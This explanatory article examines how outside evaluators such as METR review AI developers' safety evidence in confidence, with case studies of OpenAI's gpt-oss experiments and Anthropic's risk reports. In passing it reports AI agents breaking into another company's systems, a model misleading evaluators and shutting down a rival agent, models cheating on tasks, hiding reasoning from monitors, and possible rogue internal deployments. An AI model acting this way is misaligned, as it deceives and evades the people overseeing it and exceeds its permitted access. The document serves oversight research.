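# Confidential feedback from third-party evaluators to AI developers, and threats to evaluators' independence

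## Who checks AI developers from outside, and why would they raise concerns in private?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests a company's AI systems or reviews its safety evidence and practices. The relevant developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They test their own models and often publish some of the results at release in a document called a system card. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that companies write and grade their own tests, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

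Outside evaluators are meant to provide an otherwise missing second opinion. But most see unreleased models only under a confidentiality agreement, so they usually raise concerns with the developer first. The public learns of some of these concerns later, or none at all.

### The evaluators

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide work as third-party evaluators, according to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes legislation on independent checks of AI companies, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (autumn 2026). Most of the prominent ones are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how far AI systems can act on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests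 what models can do in biology, and Redwood Research works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

Commercial firms have begun to join them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Governments also run evaluators, and the best known is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the group as a joint effort to build recognised ways of measuring advanced AI. A state evaluator can draw on intelligence and weapons expertise that a nonprofit does not have.

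### What they do

Most outside work so far has been remote testing of a model shortly before release (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Capability tests of this kind measure what the model can do, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual methods. Evaluators ask the model sets of questions and have software mark the answers. They also give it tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Specialists may spend days probing it by hand, which is called red-teaming. In an uplift study, evaluators compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, an internet search. A propensity test instead measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, whatever it is able to do.

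Evaluations take time. UK AISI expected its lightest automated round to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its most thorough to take several weeks. NPR found in SecureBio's own disclosure that SecureBio had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, cut down its plans to fit, and received four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio was reporting against, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

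An evaluator can also do a methodology review, which examines the developer's tests without repeating them. For example, an August 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says a reviewer might ask whether a test meant to detect help with biological weapons measures that or only general knowledge of microbiology. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but it will not catch a mistake made while running a good one.

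Reviewing a risk report is wider in scope. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are, and the evaluator follows the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR read that argument together with non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support the argument, a conclusion a reviewer can reach without believing that the risk is high.

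Some outside evaluators investigate incidents. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how its AI agents had come to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access to internal systems and employees. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's tools for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to be inside because a model can do harm within the company long before release, and because much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, which nobody can test from outside.

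The Frontier Model Forum also lists a use of outsiders it calls supplementation, in which experts such as biologists or security specialists design tests for the developer's internal use. This help is useful, but it shouldn't count as a check on the developer.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks and gives a small evaluator access until then. On the sixth day a tester finds that the model, working alone with ordinary software tools, can break into the control system of a common make of water pump. The developer's own tests missed this.

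Non-public information is anything the evaluator learns only through the access the developer gives it, including the fact that the model exists. The evaluator has to decide whom to tell. Its daily contact is an engineer on the safety team. It could escalate to the senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in a serious case to a government body, if its contract and the law allow. Private feedback is any finding, criticism or recommendation that the evaluator gives the developer without making it public, or before making it public.

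If the evaluator reports the finding that afternoon, the developer has about a week to retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the release. Waiting for the final report would leave almost no time to act. Posting the finding online would break the contract and might tip off someone with a similar model.

The amount of detail evaluators share depends on the audience. The developer's engineers need the exact instructions and the full record of the attack to reproduce it. A public report could state that the model was able to attack some industrial equipment unaided, without explaining how.

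Suppose the developer adds a filter and writes a risk report arguing that the danger is now small. The evaluator has no time to retest the filter, but it can do a methodology review of the developer's test. It may also want to publish that the released version includes the filter, which it cannot verify. The developer can formally confirm this for publication. Such a confirmation is called an attestation, and it relies on the developer's honesty.

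A contract can give the developer a right of approval over the evaluator's report. The evaluator then can't publish any of it until the developer agrees, so the developer can hold back the whole report by not answering. A power of redaction is narrower because it only lets the developer remove specific passages before publication. The evaluator can then add a redaction statement, a public note on whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions.

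The testers may say among themselves that the developer skipped the pump test because it was racing a competitor. The evaluator may have records to prove the claim about conduct, that the developer skipped the test. But its access to a model gives it no comparable evidence of the executives' motives.

### The case for private feedback, and its costs

Much of the confidentiality exists because developers give outsiders access to unreleased models on the understanding that they will not talk about them. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes restricting even the timing of a test and the developer's name, as well as what the model can do, to the researchers directly involved.

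One good reason to raise concerns in private is that a developer that learns before release which attacks got through can strengthen its safeguards. UK AISI wants testing periods long enough for evaluators to report such findings in time. Publishing some details would also help attackers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in an essay that UK AISI summarises, argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" of the rest. Evaluators would withhold chemical, biological or cyber test material and methods of getting round safeguards. Published test questions can also leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test.

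Developers also have commercial secrets, which for Anthropic include details of its training methods and computing power, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Evaluators keep secrets too. UK AISI asks for guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it had not yet worked out how to tell a developer about a finding that touched on national security.

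Evaluators also make mistakes. They may fail to draw out a model's full ability, or overstate it by tuning their set-up on the same tasks they later score. The developer's engineers know the model better and can spot such errors in a draft. METR sent participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a week before the planned publication date. It did so to give notice, not to seek approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response.

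These reasons justify very different amounts of confidentiality. Correcting errors takes days. A fix may take weeks, and once it works there is little reason to hide that the problem existed. Instructions for an attack should stay private permanently, but the fact that the attack worked need not. Trade secrets are harder to assess, because an outsider can hardly judge what a detail is worth to a competitor, and a developer could use the label for something merely embarrassing. Evaluators also accept confidentiality as a condition of access, but that doesn't show that keeping a given secret serves the public interest.

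Private feedback mostly disadvantages people outside the developer and the evaluator. They cannot check a finding they have never seen, or tell whether an evaluator kept quiet because it found nothing or because its contract forbade it to speak. The developer also still decides what to do, and can release the model unchanged without ever mentioning the exchange. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers name a senior employee to answer for the response to each embedded assessment, and publish which recommendations they intend to adopt. Measures like these could at least let outsiders see whether a warning had any effect.

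### Auditors, regulators, campaigners and whistleblowers

People often call evaluators auditors, a description METR corrected in a post of 30 May 2024, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Beth Barnes of METR wrote that the organisation had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had been informal pilots or research collaborations. All of it fell under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one had formally committed to considering its results when deciding on release. On GPT-4, the testers also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version OpenAI released. METR worried that people might wrongly assume it was overseeing all the big developers and would speak up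 if something were badly wrong.

For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff had moved into Anthropic with the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. In November, OpenAI announced a narrower scheme for staff from four organisations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

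METR now has access closer to an auditor's and much of the freedom to publish that it lacked in 2024, but its work still differs from an audit. An auditor checks a company against an agreed standard and gives an opinion that others rely on. New laws such as Illinois's SB 315 are only starting to create that role in AI. UK AISI thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify any system as safe, and METR cautioned that its 2026 pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

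An evaluator works under a contract and lacks a regulator's legal powers. Under the European Commission's draft rules, the Commission's access would cover a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the company's employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). An evaluator can request the same access, but if the developer refuses, the evaluator can only accept that or withdraw.

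Campaign groups argue for an outcome, such as a law or a halt to development, and can rely entirely on public information. An evaluator may hold strong views on the same questions, but it wants readers to trust its measurements whether or not they share those views.

A third-party evaluator works under an agreement with the developer that sets in advance what it may disclose, unlike a whistleblower, who is an insider revealing what an employer wants kept quiet, often at the risk of losing their job. Employees may also take concerns to an evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this.

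### Independence and what threatens it

Independence here means the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods, reach its conclusions and publish them without pressure from the developer. It can erode even when nobody presses the evaluator to change a conclusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that working conditions can lead assessors to favour quick, numerical tests over slower investigation of how people and systems interact.

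Five threats recur in the evidence:

- Control of access: the developer decides who may test a model, how deeply and for how long, which leaves outside evaluation dependent on the goodwill of a few companies, in the judgement of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).
- Control of publication: a right of approval, or a loosely worded power to redact, lets a developer keep an unwelcome finding from the public.
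- Money: fees, other business with the developer or free use of its models give an evaluator something to lose, and even METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, accepts free access and model usage, according to METR's *Featured Research*.
- Personal ties: the few people with the right skills have often worked with, befriended or lived alongside the staff whose work they now assess.
- Fear of losing the relationship: METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot, in which any of them could withdraw silently, and made it slower to contest redactions.

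## How does a private review change what a developer does or says?

Most private feedback leaves no public trace, so its effect is hard to judge. Two sets of reviews are better documented, because the developer and at least one reviewer published accounts of them. In 2025, outside reviewers commented on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model the company was about to give away. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports. In both cases, the reviewers worked mainly from evidence the developer had produced and chosen to share.

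### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and OpenAI can do little about that after release. Before releasing the model in August 2025, the company tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and then to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at that level gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

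Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat such an experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as the reason for asking outsiders to review the method instead. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to METR (2025), OpenAI sent them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. OpenAI also answered their questions for an hour. The draft results came from an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after the reviewers had replied, so their advice could still affect the work.

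OpenAI also set criteria for the recommendations. Each had to concern either further tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, bear on catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. In an earlier version of the guidelines, OpenAI had also invited suggestions for reducing the danger. Nobody asked METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed might do.

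METR sent 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a strong score there might decide whether OpenAI classed a model as High. The table shows what happened to the six urgent recommendations, according to METR.

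| METR's request | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that had overstated performance and reran all models | Implemented |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Show whether more computing at test time improves biology and hacking scores | Published this for one evaluation | Implemented |
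| State the assumed attacker's skills, data and computing power | Described the attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
| Publish and justify the criteria for "High" | Described a "holistic" judgement and explained why ProtocolQA was useful | Partly addressed |

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers. It had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR reports that OpenAI acted on nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's breakdown lists only eight as implemented, so the ninth is probably the request about criteria. The two sets of figures don't quite match. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the total leaves five for the other reviewers, but subtracting METR's six urgent ones from the 12 leaves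 six. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or recorded a different level of urgency for some.

OpenAI gave reasons for declining the other three urgent requests. The first request was to give the model many attempts at every test and count the best one. OpenAI had already done some of this and expected a full rerun to add little. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said it kept the test because it provided information no other test did, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope. The third was to estimate what an attacker could achieve by combining closed models with an open one that answers what they refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the estimate would reveal little. These answers are reasonable, but two rest on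 internal testing that readers can't inspect.

OpenAI's model card lists the request about criteria among the recommendations the company implemented, but METR disagreed and raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI then told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether the company fixed its standard before it saw the results.

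It is also hard to tell which changes the reviewers caused. OpenAI's model card credits them with the extra training data on faulty protocols. Wallace and colleagues instead attribute the data to their first experiments, which had shown that the model lagged furthest behind experts in this area. Both explanations can be true, since a reviewer may press for something the developer already has in mind. Comparing the early draft with the published paper would help settle such questions. METR had mentioned differences between the two when discussing the criteria in a post that its nondisclosure agreement required it to submit for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because the company treats the content of unreleased drafts as confidential.

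After the additional training, gpt-oss still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either biology or hacking, and the company released it. The reviewers made the experiment more demanding, which makes the result more reassuring, but there is no sign that they changed the decision to release the model.

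### Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the company's first risk report. It covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use, and assessed the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe. The report rated this risk very low but not negligible. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, who wrote it, describe it as practice for obligations the company might later take on.

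METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the two sides worked. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of its report, with the passages it planned to remove marked. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and it soon received a draft of the company's internal review. METR then sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether the model had ever deliberately underperformed in tests. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

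One of Anthropic's answers to METR led to a correction. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading that text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious things, the model may learn not to write them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the clearest case in these documents of a private question changing what a developer told the public, because METR recorded the original answer, the question and the changed answer.

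An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. The version METR published on 28 October, after Anthropic's revisions, listed three significant and nine minor ones. The drop probably understates how much Anthropic changed, because some of the problems in the published version were new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but it disagreed mainly with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that concealing a bad motive might be simple enough to need no written reasoning, in which case the monitors would have nothing to detect.

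Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, went through a similar exchange in early 2026. METR received the draft on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic delivered a revised report on 3 March, and METR published two reviews on 12 March, one for each version. METR did the same in May for its review of Anthropic's section on automated research. It advises readers to use the review of the version it first received. Otherwise a developer could use the private review to fix the weak points in its report and then publish only the more favorable review.

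Readers can also compare the pair to see which objections a revision addressed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on the March version drops two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, a late stage of training by reward, as the main way a model could acquire dangerous goals, when METR had pointed out that earlier stages could produce them too.

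METR's two largest objections remained after the revision. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 had harmful aims by placing it in invented scenarios. METR thought the model could probably recognise these as artificial and behave better as a result. METR also listed misconduct observed elsewhere, which suggested that Anthropic's tests might have missed more. In METR's own measurements, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although the set-ups and detection methods differed.

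METR's other objection was to how Anthropic had ruled out dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR noted that three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

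Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied mainly on the same survey. METR examined the survey more closely in the review it published in May. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it near zero would have given the same reply. Employees could also see from the title and opening line that the company would use the survey to decide whether a higher level of safeguards applied. METR now saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's summary of the result was inaccurate.

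METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary and dropped that objection from its updated review, but it still judged the evidence inadequate. METR also thought the argument overlooked a danger short of full automation. Progress could speed up enormously if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction. METR still accepted that the risk was very low because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

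In both 2026 reviews, the objections that disappeared were mostly ones Anthropic could meet by rewriting a passage or supplying a fact. Those that called for new experiments or a better survey remained. Timing explains much of this, because a developer that wants a review to improve its evidence has to ask for it early. Anthropic had under three weeks between receiving the first questions on Opus 4.6 and delivering its revised report, whereas OpenAI's reviewers gave their advice before the main experiments had begun.

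### How METR judges redactions

A reviewer who has read the full text can tell the public whether a developer removed passages for good reason. For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions under four headings, which METR used again in March 2026:

- Scope: how much the developer removed, and what kind of material it was.
- Justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the developer gave publicly.
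- Balance of interests: whether the redactions weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in knowing.
- Materiality: whether anything removed matters to the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

METR did not fully agree with Anthropic's reasons for two of the redactions in the report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote. It said it removed four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic had also stated. Anthropic said it removed the fifth for public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been a more accurate label.

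METR judged that publishing any of the five removed passages would do Anthropic some harm and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little harm. The removed text had little influence on METR's conclusions. Before publishing its own review, METR also rephrased a detail about how much Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to reveal less, and disclosed that it had done so.

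The materiality test gave a different result in 2025. The most important withheld information was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold it, but recommended telling readers what kind of information was missing. The final report stated that METR had seen such an estimate, without disclosing it, so readers learned that part of METR's agreement rested on something they could not check.

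These tests apply only to material a developer cuts from a document, so they miss anything it left out from the start. Anthropic gave METR information about Opus 4.6 in private messages that did not appear in the report, and METR did not judge whether it should have. The February section on automated research had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal surveys and monitoring that Anthropic had only summarised. A report can therefore pass all four tests even if most of its evidence stays private.

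### Whether later reports answered the criticism

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. ITmedia attributes the change to the behaviour of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, which had misled evaluators and shut down a competing AI agent in controlled tests. The more cautious rating is also consistent with feedback from METR, which had twice told Anthropic that it was overstating its evidence on this subject, but Anthropic might have raised the rating without that feedback.

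The August report also addressed the danger that METR thought the February argument had missed, which was that AI could accelerate research without fully automating it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. This is weak evidence that METR prompted the change, because Anthropic was already watching for signs of acceleration when METR began its spring review.

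In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and welcomed the steps the company proposed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses one part of the August report under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". The problem remained after ten months of attention, though by then Anthropic was at least disclosing it itself.

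METR reviewed the August report in two parts, publishing its assessment of the misalignment section on 20 October and of the automated research section on 5 November. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summed up METR's October position as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk was low. METR had taken the same position in March and May. If an evaluator keeps accepting the conclusion while faulting the argument, the developer has little reason to fix the argument, since the overall finding is favourable either way.

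By autumn, METR could check Anthropic's account of automated research in a way it could not in the spring. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data and employees to study how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by thezvi, gives the main results. Since October 2025, the abilities of Anthropic's models had grown about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

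METR's figure does not directly contradict Anthropic's August statement. Anthropic had estimated how much AI sped up its research, whereas METR measured how quickly the models improved and could use more recent data. Still, METR had moved from criticising a survey of 16 people to making its own estimate, and its conclusion was more alarming than in the spring.

METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. The public could therefore see little of the basis for METR's conclusions. This is according to METR's redaction statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR added a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers would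 have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. In its industry-wide risk report, by contrast, METR had been able to state that no additional redacted material was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

### When the developer chooses the evidence

A list of adopted recommendations, such as OpenAI's, is weaker evidence of influence than a correction like the one about training pressure. Reviewers can split one large request into five small ones, and the developer's rules may exclude the most demanding requests before anyone counts them. A developer can also adopt an idea it already planned to pursue. Dated versions from before and after the review are better evidence, if the reviewer may publish the comparison. Stress tests of internal monitoring are a more direct check, because outsiders have privately reported weaknesses to developers, who have fixed some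 of them.

None of these reviews shows that feedback stopped or delayed a release. The reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 could hardly have delayed one, since the public was already using the models. They could still change how Anthropic described the risk, and possibly how it tested and monitored later models. For instance, METR recommended that Anthropic extend automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 10% of activity to nearly all of it.

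A reviewer can't ask about a problem it has no reason to suspect. METR tried to guard against this in 2025 by requesting interviews with Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By publication, however, METR had interviewed only one person, whose answers did not substantially conflict with the company's. METR also had no direct way to verify the estimates of computing power that mattered to its conclusion. A favourable verdict on "adequacy of information" in these reviews therefore covers only whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and whether it could easily have added something useful. METR could not certify that the company had disclosed everything relevant.

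A private answer can also lead an evaluator to withdraw an objection without letting the public judge the answer. Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR originally complained that Anthropic had not investigated why. After Anthropic explained the cause privately, METR withdrew the complaint and marked it as resolved by private correspondence, but did not publish the explanation.

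In another exchange, Anthropic told METR, unprompted, that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published scores suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR would not have learned of these problems from the published report.

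METR's best protection against selective evidence was information that Anthropic did not control. In both March and May, METR relied partly on its own tests and on the public's experience of using Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report also covered a system it called "Model 2", which the company was using internally but had not released, so METR had no public experience of it to draw on.

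## How do evaluators keep confidences and avoid taking sides in public?

An evaluator that works with rival developers learns things about each that the others would like to know. It has to keep those secrets, in some cases from its own staff, and still tell the public something useful. METR described its procedures for this in February 2026. The same month, it began work on the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it held confidential material from four competitors at once.

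### Keeping secrets inside METR

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which only the people working on a particular project can see. The levels cover information about unreleased models, METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. Staff start the names of documents and chat channels with the level, so nobody has to remember how sensitive a subject is. Technical controls stop staff from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for external sharing.

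When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR makes up an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the company. This habit makes them less likely to reveal the real names by accident elsewhere.

At METR, only the researchers working on an evaluation can query the model or read its outputs. For each evaluation, METR also makes secret copies of its analysis code, which the core team normally shares, and of the software that lets a model use tools, which is public. Only people on that project can open these copies, because the changes they make for one model could give colleagues clues about it.

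METR gives new staff one-to-one training, including mock questioning to practise responding to sensitive questions, and provides them with standard answers. It keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews them afterwards. Because the log depends on people admitting mistakes, METR publicly thanks staff who handle secrets carefully and has a chat channel for reporting possible lapses.

Many of the slips METR warns about are mundane, such as a meeting title appearing on the screen outside a booked room or a conversation carrying through a thin wall. METR also warns staff to be careful about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge, since a sudden change in a researcher's forecast could reveal what the researcher has seen.

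Separating the teams means a colleague outside the project can't look through the model's answers and point out a mistake, so the quality of the work depends more on the few people inside it.

METR also has to protect the material from hackers and disloyal employees. Most of its services accept logins only from approved devices, its systems escalate any security alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours, and outside experts advise on its defences. In an *Updates* entry of 31 August 2026, METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive either time.

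### Why denying access can reveal something

METR's list of easy slips includes confirming that it does *not* have access to something. Suppose a journalist asks an evaluator's employee whether she is testing unreleased models from companies A, B and C. If she truthfully says no about A and B but declines to comment on C, the journalist can guess that she is testing C's model.

Her refusal revealed this only because she had been willing to deny the others. To protect C, she has to decline to comment on all three companies, even in months when she is testing nothing, so that her answer doesn't depend on whether she has a secret to keep.

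This prevents staff from saying some things that are true and harmless. In 2024, METR worried that people might assume it was overseeing all the big developers. Under its current rules, if someone makes that assumption about an unreleased model, staff can't simply reply that METR has never seen it.

METR can correct the record later, when it publishes its results. Its website lists 15 evaluations and labels each as either a partnership or a project with no company involvement. Twelve are partnerships, and the other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But the list includes only published work, so it can't show which companies refused access or whether any private test ended without a report.

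### What METR staff may say about a developer

Under METR's policy, staff who comment on developers should rely only on public evidence and say that they are doing so. They may make specific points but should avoid overall judgements.

METR gives examples of what its staff may and should not say. Staff may say that a company's frontier safety policy, its published plan for managing severe risks, lacks a component METR recommends. They may also say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. They should not say that a company "has nothing that comes close to this level of capability", or that no company has anything close to being able to do a certain task.

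Anyone can check the permitted statements against the safety policy or the published scores. The discouraged statements are claims about everything a company has, including unreleased models, so a listener would reasonably assume that a METR researcher who makes one has seen those models. If the researcher makes such a claim freely one month and avoids the subject the next, the change is a clue, just as a selective denial is.

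METR makes an exception for official communication, where the organisation can work out in advance what a statement would reveal. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, for example, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust. A researcher could not have said that about the companies' unreleased models in casual conversation.

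In November, Ajeya Cotra commented that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Her comment is closer to the permitted examples. As quoted by thezvi, she presented it as her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, and it was about one company and one threshold. Readers could compare the policy with the published report, though they could not see the evidence Anthropic had removed from the report.

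The rule is harder to follow when public information is wrong. Suppose a developer announces that it monitors everything its AI agents do, and an evaluator's employee knows from private access that it doesn't. Someone on a conference panel asks her about the monitoring. She would break her confidentiality agreement by contradicting the announcement, but repeating it, even as the company's own claim, would lend it credibility she knows it doesn't deserve. Her best option is to decline to discuss the subject, but this protects the secret only if she would also decline if the announcement were true.

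If an evaluator stays silent about a false claim because the fact that disproves it is confidential, the claim goes uncorrected. To correct it publicly, the evaluator needs the developer's permission to publish the fact, or an agreement that lets the evaluator publish a conclusion based on the fact without revealing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* used both arrangements.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

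METR began the exercise by negotiating contracts, and its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised it on the negotiations and on the structure of the pilot. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI instead of testing one model shortly before release, because it wanted a process it could repeat regularly.

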